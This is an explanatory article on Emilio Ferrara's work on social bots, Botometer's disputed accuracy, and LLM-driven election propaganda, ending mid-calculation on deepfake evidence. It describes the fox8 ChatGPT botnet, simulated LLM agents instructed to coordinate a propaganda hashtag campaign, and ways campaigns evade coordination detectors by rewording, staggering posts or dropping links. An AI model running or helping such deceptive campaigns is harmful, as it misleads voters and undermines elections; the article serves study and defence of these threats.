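# Emilio Ferrara's warnings about generative AI, social bots and election interference

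## Social bots and Ferrara's work on them before ChatGPT

A social bot is a social media account run wholly or partly by software. Some bots pass on news or disaster warnings. Others pose as people and make a candidate, a company or a rumour look more popular than it is. Emilio Ferrara is a professor of computer science and communication at the University of Southern California. In *How Twitter bots affected the US presidential campaign*, he writes that he has studied online discussion since 2012. He helped build Botometer, a widely used tool for finding bots on Twitter (now X), and co-wrote an early study counting the bots in a US presidential election.

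From 2023, Ferrara warned that large language models, AI systems that write text in response to instructions, would make such accounts cheaper to run, harder to detect and more dangerous to elections. The warning is based on a decade of earlier research that is itself disputed. Critics doubt that anyone has counted bots reliably, and whether bots change many minds is also in doubt.

### What counts as a social bot

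*The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2014) defined a social bot as a program that produces content and interacts with people while trying to imitate them and possibly alter their behaviour. *Social Bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2023), a handbook chapter that Ferrara co-wrote, does not require imitation. It includes any account that algorithms partly control and that can post and interact automatically. The choice of definition affects how many bots a study counts. Under the broader one, a politician's office that schedules posts through software may be running a bot, even though it is deceiving no one.

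Many bots are harmless or useful, such as those that collect headlines, answer customers' questions or share new research papers. But even well-intentioned bots can cause harm. Ferrara and colleagues recount that after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, false accusations circulated on Twitter mostly because bots retweeted posts without checking the source.

Malicious bots have been used for more than political propaganda. During the 2010 US midterm elections, bots posted thousands of tweets that linked to fake news sites, praising some candidates and smearing others. Another campaign simulated a lively discussion of a small technology company called Cynk. Automatic trading programs detected the discussion and bought shares, and the company's market value rose 200-fold, to $5 billion, before trading stopped. Ferrara and colleagues thought the false popularity in these cases was new. A group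 of bots can make a claim look widely endorsed, whether or not it is true.

### How a detector works

Botometer went online in 2014 under the name BotOrNot. *BotOrNot*, a 2016 paper by Davis, Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, described how it worked. The researchers started with labelled examples of about 15,000 bots and 16,000 human accounts. A team at Texas A&M University had found the bots by creating Twitter accounts that posted only gibberish and collecting the accounts that followed them, reasoning that no person would want to read such posts.

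For each account, the program then downloads up to 200 recent tweets, along with up to 100 tweets by others that mention the account. From this material it computes more than 1,000 numbers, called features. Some describe the profile, such as its language and creation date. Others describe the posting rate and the gaps between posts, the parts of speech and emotional tone of the text, the follower counts of the account's contacts, and the network of retweets and mentions around it. No single feature is enough to identify a bot, but in the training data, bots retweeted more than people did, wrote fewer tweets of their own and had newer accounts.

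Researchers then train a classifier, a program that learns from the labelled examples which combinations of features go with which label. Botometer's early versions used a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to an account's features and outputs "bot" or "human". The score is the share of trees that output "bot". Researchers who want a yes-or-no answer pick a threshold, very often 0.5, and treat every account that scores above it as a bot.

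Users regularly misread the score as the probability that an account is a bot. That probability also depends on how common bots are, so an account that 60% of the trees classify as a bot may not have a 60% chance of being one. According to Yang and colleagues, the third version of Botometer added a separate figure that accounts for this by assuming that 15% of all accounts are bots.

Davis and colleagues' headline measure of quality was an "area under the curve" of 0.95. This means that if one picks a bot and a person at random from the test data, the bot gets the higher score 95% of the time. The figure is easy to misread as the share of labels that are right at a given threshold. Davis and colleagues added that it probably overstated current performance, because the training data were old. When Yang and colleagues tested classifiers on a different collection of accounts from the one used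 for training, many did much worse than on familiar data.

### The election studies of 2016 and 2017

Ferrara became known outside his field for a study that applied this tool to tweets about the contest between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. In *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion*, Bessi and Ferrara (2016) used 23 hashtags and keywords to collect 20.7 million tweets from nearly 2.8 million accounts in three periods between 16 September and 21 October 2016.

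Twitter limited data requests, so they tested only the 50,000 most active accounts, which had written about 60% of the tweets. The results at a threshold of 0.5 were as follows.

| Label | Accounts | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Likely bot | 7,183 | 2.3 million |
| Human | 40,163 | 10.3 million |
| Undecided, suspended or deleted | 2,654 | not reported |

Bessi and Ferrara extrapolated from these figures to the whole population and estimated that at least 400,000 accounts, roughly 15%, were bots, and that they posted 3.8 million tweets, about a fifth of the conversation.

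The extrapolation is the weak step because the 50,000 accounts were the busiest 2%, not a random sample, and the detector uses heavy posting as one sign of a bot. Nothing in the data shows that the millions of people who tweeted once or twice about a debate included the same proportion of bots. The estimated share of tweets written by bots is more reliable, since the tested accounts wrote most of the tweets, but it still depends on the labels being right. Bessi and Ferrara manually checked the few hundred highest-scoring accounts to make sure they weren't news agencies or party offices, but this check left out the accounts just above the threshold, where most mistakes are likely.

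They also found that human users replied to other humans about ten times as often as to supposed bots, but retweeted both at about the same rate. So the bots of 2016 seem to have been poor at conversation but fairly good at getting people to share their material. Their weakness in conversation matters for the later argument about language models.

*Disinformation and Social Bot Operations* (Ferrara, 2017) applied the same approach of hand-picked hashtags and keywords to the French presidential election of May 2017. It concentrated on "MacronLeaks", a campaign built around a hack of the candidate Emmanuel Macron's team. The volume of tweets surged just before the vote, to a peak of nearly 300 a minute. The users who took up the leak were mostly foreigners already interested in the alt-right, rather than a cross-section of French voters. In an overview, *Bots, elections, and social media* (2019),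 Ferrara pointed out that bursts of bot posts often came slightly before bursts of human posts, and suggested that bots can set off cascades of disinformation. Perhaps they can, but the timing is weak evidence for it, because software reacts to news faster than people do and would post first even if everyone ignored it.

### How many of the bots were people?

Suppose that 5% of accounts are bots and that a detector is right 95% of the time, on bots and on people alike. Among 10,000 accounts there are 500 bots and 9,500 people. The detector correctly flags 475 of the bots. It also flags 5% of the people, which is another 475. In the notation of Bayes' theorem:

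P(bot | flagged) = (0.95 × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.5

Half of the flagged accounts belong to people, whom researchers call false positives, even though the detector is rarely wrong about any one account. The detector also overcounts bots, flagging 950 accounts when only 500 are bots. The share of people among the flagged accounts would fall to 23% if 15% of all accounts were bots, and rise to 84% if only 1% were.

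The same arithmetic can estimate the true share of bots from the share a detector flags. Of the accounts Bessi and Ferrara managed to label, about 15% were classified as bots. With a detector as good as the one in the example, the true share would be about 11%. If the detector wrongly flagged 12% of people instead of 5%, the true share would be about 4%. The estimate depends heavily on the false positive rate among the accounts under study, which Bessi and Ferrara did not measure.

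Botometer's error rate may have been high. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, ran the tool on accounts of known people and organisations. In April 2018 it classified 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots. A year later the figure had fallen to 0.4%, which they suspected was because the developers had added those accounts to the training data. In May 2019 the tool still flagged 12% of Nobel laureates and 17.7% of Reuters journalists. It also missed 60.7% of the real bots in one public collection.

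Their theoretical objection is that the method is circular. To choose a sensible threshold, a researcher needs to know roughly how common bots are, which is what the study sets out to measure. The lower the threshold, the more accounts the study counts as bots.

Gallwitz and Kreil then checked accounts that Botometer had flagged in real studies. One earlier study had estimated that 9.9% of the followers of German political parties were bots. When they repeated it in 2019 with the same threshold, they got 51.8%. They inspected 109 of the flagged accounts and judged that none was a bot; more than a fifth had tweeted only once. They also examined 121 supposed bots from a study of tweets about vaccines and found that 116 were people or organisations with no sign of automation. The other five used some automation, but none of it to spread disinformation. They concluded that studies using Botometer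 had investigated little except false positives.

Ferrara and his co-authors continued to recommend Botometer. In the handbook chapter, Yang and colleagues call it one of the best choices among existing detectors, but concede that it is less accurate on accounts unlike those in its training data. Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), who included two of Ferrara's Botometer colleagues but not Ferrara himself, responded directly to Gallwitz and Kreil in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*. They accuse the pair of cherry-picking and of attacking a straw man. They argue that Congress is a poor test of how the tool treats ordinary users, because staff often run politicians' accounts through dedicated software. They also say that Gallwitz and Kreil used a different version of the detector from the one in the German study, counted partly automated accounts as human, and inspected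 only 0.04% of the accounts they had flagged.

The objections about Congress and definitions are fair. That the sample covered only 0.04% of the population matters much less, because a sample's precision depends on its size, not on the fraction of the population it covers. If the 109 accounts were representative, finding no bots among them makes a true share above about 3% unlikely. Cresci and colleagues also say that the vaccine check assumed suspended accounts were human, but Gallwitz and Kreil set aside 11 deleted accounts and applied the rate among the remaining 121 to the whole list. Even if all 11 had been malicious bots, 88% of the sample would still have been human.

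Inspection by eye also has limits. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) reports an experiment in which technically skilled volunteers recognised only 24% of newer bots, compared with 91% of older ones. Gallwitz and Kreil worked harder than volunteers would, tracing many owners by name, but they could still have mistaken a well-made bot for a person.

The two sides are closer in practice than their language suggests. Ferrara and colleagues wrote in 2014 that false positives are "the worst types of errors", since a real user can lose an account. Yang and colleagues advise against arbitrary thresholds and recommend comparing whole distributions of scores, or labelling a fresh sample from the population under study. Cresci and colleagues deny that detection is a solved problem, but they show that it has been useful. Platforms have removed malicious accounts that researchers found,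 and independent removals have matched some research findings. This is good evidence that malicious bots exist, contrary to the strongest claims of Gallwitz and Kreil. It does little to support a figure such as 15%, which is best treated as a rough estimate that may be several times too high.

### Presence and effect

Even a perfect count would not show that bots changed an election. A voter has to see a bot's post, take it seriously and then vote differently because of it. Bessi and Ferrara had evidence that people retweeted the suspected bots, which suggests that people saw the posts but not that they changed their votes. Ferrara went further in a statement that UIC Today carried in *UIC journal shows ‘bots’ sway political discourse, could impact election*. He said that bots "could threaten the very integrity of the 2016 U.S. presidential election", which describes a possible threat, not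 an observed effect.

The best direct evidence concerns a related group of accounts, those of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake American personas. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election and its relationship to attitudes and voting behavior* (Eady et al., 2023) linked repeated surveys of US respondents to their Twitter feeds. Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, which was concentrated among strong Republicans, who had the least room to move towards Trump. Posts from ordinary news media and politicians far outnumbered the Russian ones. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

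This is strong evidence against a large effect through Twitter. It does not rule out a small one, and it does not cover other platforms or the hacking of Democratic emails. The agency's accounts were also not all bots, since paid staff wrote many of the posts.

Ferrara has sometimes overstated his sources' evidence for the effects of bots. *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (Ferrara, 2023) cites *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) for the finding that false news spread faster than true news "partially due to the activity of social bots". Vosoughi, Roy and Aral followed about 126,000 stories on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, and found that false ones travelled farther and faster. But when they compared results with and without suspected bots, they found that bots sped up true and false stories by about the same amount. They concluded that the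 difference came from people, who were more likely to pass on the false stories.

Other work gives bots a larger role. Yang and colleagues cite research finding that bots shared low-credibility articles soon after they appeared and aimed their posts at popular users, which may have helped the articles spread. Cresci and colleagues list studies on both sides and find no scientific consensus on how much bots influence the people who see them. They note that most research has focused on detecting bots rather than measuring their effects.

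## How language models change social bots

The suspected bots of 2016 got plenty of retweets but few replies from people. A bot that uses a large language model (LLM) might not share that weakness, because it can write a fresh post on any subject and answer whoever responds. In *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*, published in June 2023, Ferrara argued that LLM-powered bots would be harder to find. In *GenAI Against Humanity*, a broader survey of misuse released later that year and then published in a journal (Ferrara, 2024), he added that the technology was becoming cheap enough for almost anyone to abuse.

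The survey covers generative AI as a whole, meaning systems that produce new text, images, audio or video, and classifies its misuse by both the type of harm and the intention behind it. The four types of harm are harm to a person, such as identity theft or defamation; financial and economic damage; manipulation of information; and damage to society and its infrastructure, including threats to democratic processes. The three intentions are deception, which means misleading someone, for example in a scam; propaganda, which means promoting a political, ideological or commercial agenda; and dishonesty, which means hiding or misrepresenting the truth for personal gain or competitive advantage.

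Accounts that a language model runs to praise a candidate belong in the cell for information manipulation and propaganda. Ferrara gives nearly the same example, in which a model operates many accounts to create the illusion of a grassroots movement. The same accounts would belong in a different cell if their operator used them to promote a worthless cryptocurrency (financial damage through deception) or hound a journalist (harm to a person).

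The grid is useful mainly as a checklist. Its deception and dishonesty categories overlap, and it doesn't show which misuses are likely or how much damage they would do. Many of the entries are hypothetical, and the article's data statement reads "No data was used in this work," so the claims about cost and detection need support from other sources.

### What a model saves a propagandist

Ferrara attributes the falling cost to cheaper computing, open-source tools and interfaces that need no special skill. He doesn't estimate how much a propagandist would save, but *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) does so for writing short social media posts.

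Press reports and job advertisements, nearly all about Russian operations, suggested that writers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and produced 5 to 25 posts an hour. At those rates, a human-written post cost about 44 cents on average. A language model produced a text of the same length for 0.06 to 2.4 cents at 2023 prices.

The real saving is smaller, because Musser expected most operators to have a person check each post before it went out. The model replaces the writer but not the editor. Suppose a writer earns w dollars an hour and writes L posts in that time. Reviewing a draft is α times as fast as writing one, a share p of the drafts is usable, and the model charges c per draft. The costs of one usable post are then:

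By hand: w / L

With a model and a reviewer: (w / (αL) + c) / p

The middle values of Musser's ranges are a wage of $5.47 an hour, 15 handwritten posts an hour, review six times as fast as writing, and a model cost of one cent per draft. At these values, a handwritten post costs 36 cents, while a post drafted by the model and checked by a reviewer costs about 9 cents if three drafts in four are usable. Because the model costs so little, the method saves money roughly whenever α, the speed of reviewing relative to writing, is greater than 1/p, where p is the share of drafts that are usable. A reviewer who works six times as fast as a writer can therefore reject almost five drafts in six before the savings disappear.

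Musser repeated the calculation with 10,000 random combinations of values. On average, a model became worth using once 25% of its drafts were usable, with a 95% interval from 12% to 51%. If 75% were usable, the operator saved about two-thirds of the writing cost, or $3 million over a campaign of ten million posts, with an interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Nobody outside these operations knows their wages and output well, and the estimates of reviewing speed come from studies of programmers.

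Ferrara was probably right that language models make content cheaper, but Musser points out that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing for it. For a government, $3 million is also a small sum. Public contracts suggest that states paid private firms at least $60 million for influence operations between January 2019 and November 2020. Cheaper content probably matters more to small groups that could never have afforded to hire writers. AI companies can raise propagandists' costs by catching and banning them, but Musser found that this achieves little once a freely downloadable model is nearly as good.

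A language model can also improve the text that bots post. Stilted phrasing, mistranslated idioms and copied text have often exposed foreign influence operations, and a language model makes fewer of these mistakes.

### Which signals survive fluent text

Detectors such as Botometer combine several kinds of clues, and Ferrara expected the textual ones to weaken first. Older bots repeated themselves, relied on certain keywords and drew on few sources, but a language model can word every post differently and fit it to the conversation. His evidence was indirect, since he cited 2019 studies of much weaker models and wrote that later ones had "presumably" narrowed the gap with human writing.

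An account's behavior, as well as its wording, can suggest that it is a bot. Accounts controlled by one program may post at suspiciously similar times, follow and retweet each other more than strangers would, or share the same links across several platforms. Ferrara recommended combining these signals, but warned that bots could evade them too by changing their posting patterns and networks.

OpenAI's ChatGPT used to refuse forbidden requests with a stock reply calling itself an AI language model. Some bot operators failed to filter out these refusals, and their accounts tweeted them. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for the phrase and found it in 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts.

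In a sample of 100 of these accounts, about three-quarters appeared to belong to people who were quoting or sharing ChatGPT's output. Among the others, Yang and Menczer noticed repeated links to the same three dubious news sites, including fox8.news. Of all 9,112 accounts, 1,140 linked to at least one of the three sites. This group, which became known as the fox8 botnet, mainly promoted cryptocurrency rather than political candidates.

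The accounts were convincing individually. Most were more than seven years old, many posted selfies stolen from other sites, and they mixed original tweets, replies and retweets. Botometer rated nearly all of them as human. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, missed even the tweets whose text explicitly identified them as AI-written.

OpenAI's own text classifier was more promising in a balanced test, but it seemed to flag many genuine accounts in a random sample. Yang and Menczer averaged its scores over each account's tweets and tested it on the 1,140 bots and an equal number of people. At the best threshold, it reached an F1 score of 0.84, where 1 would mean it caught every bot and flagged no one else. At the same threshold, it flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen accounts. Yang and Menczer inspected the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious.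 One cause was very short tweets, since the classifier gave high scores to "thank you" and "amen". Another was that such bots were probably far rarer on Twitter than in the test set, where they made up half the accounts.

The fox8 accounts looked much stranger as a group. Each followed about 13 of the others and was followed by about as many, with little variation, while real users' follower counts vary enormously. Any two fox8 accounts were about 12 times as likely to be linked by a reply as two of the other accounts that had posted the phrase. Yang and Menczer conclude that coordination can reveal such a botnet. That is plausible, but they measured these patterns after finding the bots by other means, and they had picked the accounts because of their shared links. They did not show that a coordination detector would have found fox8. The operator was also careless, and a more careful operator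 might leave fewer traces.

Language models can also help defenders detect bots. In a 2024 experiment, Feng and colleagues found that detectors built on language models beat earlier ones by up to 9.1%. They also used language models to guide changes to bot accounts, which cut detectors' performance by a larger margin, up to 29.6%. The models involved are now old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

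*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tests the coordination signals directly. The researchers collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels on the messaging platform Telegram during the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran in 2025. They then inserted campaigns written by a language model, so they knew exactly which messages a detector should find.

Detectors that look for identical text, shared links or synchronised posting failed once a campaign reworded its messages, staggered them or left out the links. A detector that compares meaning across languages did better, finding loud campaigns even when they were translated. But it missed quiet ones, and it wrongly flagged some political perspectives more often than others.

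These results weaken the case for relying on signs of coordination to detect bots. Timing and shared links can still expose bots that write fluently, but only if the operator doesn't disguise those patterns. The study doesn't show how well follower networks would work for detection, because Telegram channels broadcast to subscribers and have nothing like the dense web of mutual follows in fox8.

### Generative agents, from training data to campaigners

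A generative agent is a software character controlled by a language model. It records its experiences in ordinary language, draws broader conclusions from them and uses both to plan what to do next. In 2023 Ferrara presented such agents mainly as a tool for defending against social bots. Bot detectors need labelled examples of bots and people, but these examples are scarce and soon go out of date. Researchers could have agents play both bots and people in a simulated network, where they would know the correct label for every account.

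The Telegram study shows a problem with this idea. Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a simulated copy of their Telegram channels, with a language model writing the posts, and inserted campaigns there too. Every detector failed because the simulated background messages were about 40 times more similar to one another in meaning than the real ones were. A detector trained on such data would learn to distinguish bots from background messages that don't resemble real ones.

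By 2025 Ferrara's group was using generative agents to simulate attackers. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025), which Ferrara co-wrote, placed 50 agents, all running Llama 3.3 70B, on a simulated platform modelled on Twitter. Ten were instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election. Half of these users were sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed it.

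The team compared three conditions and ran each three times, for 50 rounds. In the first, the campaigners knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they met every five rounds to review their results and propose tactics, which a separate agent combined into a shared plan.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
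| Share of campaigners' re-shares that went to each other's posts | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Similarity of campaigners' posts (ordinary agents: 0.61 to 0.63) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what campaigners re-shared (ordinary agents: 0.11) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Share of original posts with the hashtag | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Re-shares by ordinary agents per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
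| Comments by ordinary agents per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Orlando and colleagues stress that agents who knew their teammates did almost as well as agents who planned together. In the first column, campaigners who had no list of their teammates still gave them 82% of their re-shares, compared with about 18% if they had chosen among the other agents at random. This is probably because only teammates were posting the hashtag at first, so an agent trying to spread it had nobody else to amplify. Much of the coordination may result from giving ten copies of one model the same task.

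Some of the increase from the first condition to the second may have come from the agents following instructions rather than working out how to coordinate for themselves. The main text describes the agents as having no explicit coordination guidelines, but according to the appendix, the prompt that named their teammates also added "explicit instructions for coordination".

The results for the audience are weaker still. More than 80% of the sympathetic agents adopted the hashtag after seeing ten or fewer campaign posts that used it. But these agents were instances of the same language model playing a role, so their behaviour is poor evidence of how voters would respond. Neither comments nor the diversity of the audience increased. With only three runs per condition, the differences in hashtag use could be due to chance.

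In USC Viterbi's announcement *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026), study co-author Luca Luceri said that such coordination was "not a future threat: It's already technically possible". He added that disinformation campaigns could soon be fully automated and much harder to detect.

The simulation supports the point about automation because people set the goal but did not choose or approve the posts. In Musser's model, the average post costs about 44 cents when written by hand and about one cent when a language model writes it without human review. In 2023 Musser thought few operators would accept the loss of quality, but that objection is weaker now that models are better.

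The simulated campaign might have been fairly easy to detect. The campaigners' posts were far more alike than those of the ordinary agents, and the campaigners re-shared much of the same material. Coordination detectors look for these patterns. The team didn't test a detector, however, so the simulation doesn't show that such campaigns are harder to detect. An operator could tell the agents to vary their behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show how well they would do it.

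### Conversation as a threat

Ferrara's own account of the danger had changed by January 2026. In *GenAI Against Humanity*, "synthetic realities" were mainly virtual and augmented worlds. Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, uses the term for an environment in which content, identities and interactions are generated and support one another. He divides it into four layers:

- **Content:** generated text, images, audio and video.
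- **Identity:** cloned voices, forged documents and invented people with a consistent history.
- **Interaction:** conversation that adapts to the person on the other side.
- **Institutions:** elections, courts, banks and newsrooms, which depend on evidence that used to be expensive to fake.

For a group of bots, the first layer is the post, and the second is the person who seems to have written it. The third is the discussion underneath, where other invented people agree with the post and answer doubters. The fourth is the reporter or election official who has to work out whether any of it is real. Ferrara's wider worry, that people will stop trusting genuine evidence, comes from the fourth layer.

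Ferrara's account of the interaction layer has changed the most since 2023, when he treated lifelike conversation mostly as something that made bots harder to spot. He now considers it a means of persuasion in its own right. An agent can find out what someone is unsure about, choose arguments and a tone to suit them, and gradually ask for more commitment. He expects this to be more powerful than showing everyone the same false post.

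Ferrara doesn't measure this effect, but his research agenda calls for tests that would. The recent incidents he describes include a fraudulent video conference, cloned-voice robocalls and forged receipts, but none involved a language model persuading a voter in conversation. Replies to other accounts made up 36% of the fox8 bots' tweets, but Yang and Menczer didn't measure whether those replies changed anyone's mind.

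A large experiment reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) supports part of Ferrara's claim. Nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, and the conversations shifted their opinions more than a written message did. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which Ferrara emphasises, made little difference. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

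A language model can persuade people in conversation, though apparently more by supplying facts and supposed facts than by tailoring its arguments to the person. The study participants had agreed to talk to the model, whereas a bot on a social network first has to get a stranger to reply.

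## The 2024 election warnings and what was observed

In June 2024, five months before the US presidential election, Ferrara's *Charting the Landscape of Nefarious Uses of Generative Artificial Intelligence* described four ways he expected propagandists to use generative AI against voters: deepfakes, AI-powered botnets, targeted misinformation and synthetic identities. The paper was the first in a series from the 2024 Election Integrity Initiative, a project he led at USC with Luca Luceri. The project released its memos without waiting for peer review so that it could keep up with the campaign.

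### Four routes to the voter

A deepfake is generated or altered video, audio or imagery that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. Ferrara expects deepfakes to work because a realistic clip of a candidate misbehaving can spread before anyone debunks it, and because people tend to trust what they seem to see and hear more than what they read. His example is a fake video of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, telling his troops to surrender, which circulated widely before the corrections reached many viewers.

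A botnet, such as fox8, is a group of bots run together. Its accounts post, like, share and comment to make an opinion look popular, and they can crowd out genuine discussion.

In a targeted misinformation campaign, the operator uses social media data to divide voters into groups and writes a different falsehood for each. One group might see an invented story about a candidate's policies, while another might see one about the candidate's private life.

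A synthetic identity is an invented person with a generated face, biography and posting history. Someone can use one to join an online community, pose as an expert, skew an online poll or gather information about opponents.

The routes overlap, since one bot could have an invented biography and post a deepfake with a caption tailored to its followers. Ferrara says much more about how cheaply AI supplies this material than about how an unknown account finds an audience. Ben Nimmo, who investigated influence operations at OpenAI, thought finding an audience was the main obstacle. Michigan Public (2024) reported in May that he thought AI helped propagandists write more and translate better but did not solve the problem of distribution. All the operations OpenAI had disrupted by then mixed AI-generated material with other content.

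### What Ferrara said before the vote

Ferrara's public comments became more urgent as the election approached, although some of his project's warnings came from Luceri. Lee (2024), in *The 2024 Election Integrity Initiative*, a USC article of 14 August, quotes Luceri as saying that the election "could have even more malicious activity" and that bots had moved from retweeting to "the potential use of generative AI". Ferrara's quoted remarks were about monitoring: "We need to minimize the risk that any manipulation operation can escape discovery." Lee also reports, without quoting him, that Ferrara warned of false news articles, deepfake videos and fabricated celebrity endorsements.

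On 20 October, Ferrara gave an interview about the volume of AI-generated material in the campaign. USC Viterbi's *How AI deepfakes test voter confidence and election integrity* (2024) lists the interview but does not quote him.

His strongest statement came two days later, in USC's *Trust in voting* (2024), a collection of expert comments for journalists. He said generative AI posed "an unprecedented threat to the integrity of the information ecosystem". He warned that "well-motivated and well-resourced adversaries" could use it to run propaganda operations, with "potentially catastrophic effects" in close races. He thought historically marginalised groups were especially vulnerable, and advised people to treat unverified or sensational stories with "default skepticism".

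The condition about slim margins matters because a small number of voters can reverse a close result. Suppose five million people vote and the winner leads by half a percentage point, or 25,000 votes. Each voter who switches sides narrows the gap by two votes, so just over 12,500 switches would reverse the result. A campaign that reached 500,000 persuadable voters would need to convert about one in 40 of them. A survey could easily miss a shift that small, so the warning is compatible with the failure to find any effect of Russian accounts on votes in 2016. But those accounts mostly reached strong Republicans, and finding 500,000 persuadable voters may be harder than writing messages for them.

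Ferrara's warning is also hard to refute because he described what a capable adversary could do in a close race, without predicting that anyone would do it in 2024.

### What turned up in 2024

The best-known deepfake of the campaign was an automated phone call. In January 2024, it used a cloned version of President Joe Biden's voice to discourage Democrats in New Hampshire from voting in the state's primary, according to Good Morning America's *AI deepfakes a top concern for election officials with voting underway*. F5's *Three ways AI can hack the US election* reports that Steve Kramer, an American political consultant, admitted organising it. Kramer avoided the problem of distribution by calling voters directly. Biden won the primary as a write-in candidate, but his win doesn't show how many people the call kept from voting.

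Researchers at Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, including Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, identified a botnet of at least 686 accounts on X that used language models to join political conversations and had posted more than 130,000 times. The botnet was close to what Ferrara had described, but Linvill thought it would sway few voters. The title of the Clemson report, *Digital Yard Signs*, compares the accounts to the campaign signs on supporters' lawns.

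An Iranian operation interfered in the election on a very small scale, combining typical bot activity with fake personas. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2024) describes ChatGPT accounts used to write long articles for five websites and short comments in English and Spanish. More than a dozen fake personas posted the comments on X, and another posted them on Instagram.

In 2025 Ferrara's own group (Chen, Ye, Ferrara and Luceri) reported on how common AI-generated material was in a large collection of X posts about the election. They classified about 12% of the images and 1.4% of the texts as AI-generated. Roughly 10% of the accounts that shared AI images were responsible for 80% of those images, and 3% of the accounts that shared AI text were responsible for 80% of that text.

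The estimate for images is high enough to show that generated pictures were a normal part of the online campaign, unless the detector was very poor. It doesn't show that they deceived people, because it includes jokes and obvious fantasies as well as forgeries. The estimate for text is much less reliable. If a detector caught every AI-written post but also wrongly flagged 1% of human ones, a true share of just 0.4% would produce the reported 1.4%, and about 70% of the flagged posts would be mistakes. Missing many AI-written posts would instead lower the estimate.

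### The sceptics' case

*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the best-known sceptical study, appeared a month after the election. In it, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, examined 78 known uses of AI in elections around the world. Half were not intended to deceive. For the deceptive ones, they estimated what similar content would have cost without AI and concluded that it would also have been cheap. In their view, misinformation spreads mainly because people want to believe it, so increasing the supply changes little.

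The New York Academy of Sciences' *Deepfakes and democracy in the digital age* reports the view of Professor Tucker, who studies social media and politics, that the most impactful video of the 2024 campaign up to then was the unedited recording of Biden's performance in the June debate.

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is stronger against warnings about deepfakes than against warnings about botnets. An editor can make one misleading clip cheaply without AI, but writing 130,000 different posts by hand would cost more than generating them. They compare individual items, which largely leaves out this difference in volume.

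A common reply is that studies of known cases leave out the operations nobody detected. Ferrara argued something similar in January 2026, calling the incidents he had collected "illustrative lower bounds" because victims handle many cases privately or never report them. He has a point about the number of operations. Yang and Menczer found the fox8 botnet only because its operator forgot to filter out ChatGPT's refusals. But an operation with a large effect is less likely to have gone undetected, because moving many votes normally requires reaching many people, and posts that do so attract fact-checkers and reporters. Phone calls and private chats leave fewer public traces, so a successful operation could more easily stay hidden there.

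### How Ferrara's assessment changed

By April 2025 Ferrara had accepted some of the scepticism. In a passage added to the revised version of his June 2024 paper, he acknowledged that the number of confirmed cases of election interference "remains limited". He also asked whether "moral panic", a tendency to overestimate the immediate risks of new technologies, had partly shaped the debate. He still thought that AI's speed and scale justified preparing for attacks.

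The rest of the revised paper is less cautious. In the introduction, Ferrara writes that "AI-generated botnets" played a significant role in the 2016 US election, although text generators of the kind he warns about did not yet exist. The phrase may be a slip, since a later passage refers simply to "bots", but it makes a forecast about new technology look like something that has already happened.

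A list of 13 past operations has the same problem. Every election in it took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The entry for France in 2017 includes deepfakes, although the list cites Ferrara's own study of that election, which was about hacked material and bots. Several entries also give "influenced public opinion" as the outcome, and the one for Italy in 2018 includes the claim that the campaigns "affected election outcomes". As with the 2016 bot counts, evidence that propaganda was present does not establish that it had these effects.

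### When people stop believing true evidence

Ferrara (2024) describes a different danger in *What Are The Risks of Living in a GenAI Synthetic Reality?*, published in November, the month of the election. He suggests that society may come to assume that digital content is fake and accept only direct experience as real. He calls this generative AI's "profound paradox", since people may stop trusting any evidence when the technology can produce convincing evidence of anything.

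Ferrara develops the idea in his January 2026 paper, arguing that once fakes are cheap to make, suspicion becomes rational, and people incriminated by a genuine recording can call it a fake. He distinguishes credulity, in which people believe convincing fabrications, from cynicism, in which they believe nothing. He also expects an "epistemic tax", the extra time and money that newsrooms, courts and businesses must spend to establish what happened.

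Bayes' theorem shows why the suspicion can be rational. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 10% chance that a politician took a bribe, and then sees a video of it. If the politician did take the bribe, the chance that such a video would appear is 50%. When forgery is difficult, the chance that one would appear even if the politician were innocent is 0.5%. When forgery is easy, it might be 10%. The voter should then conclude:

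Forgery difficult: P(bribe | video) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.005 × 0.9) = 92%

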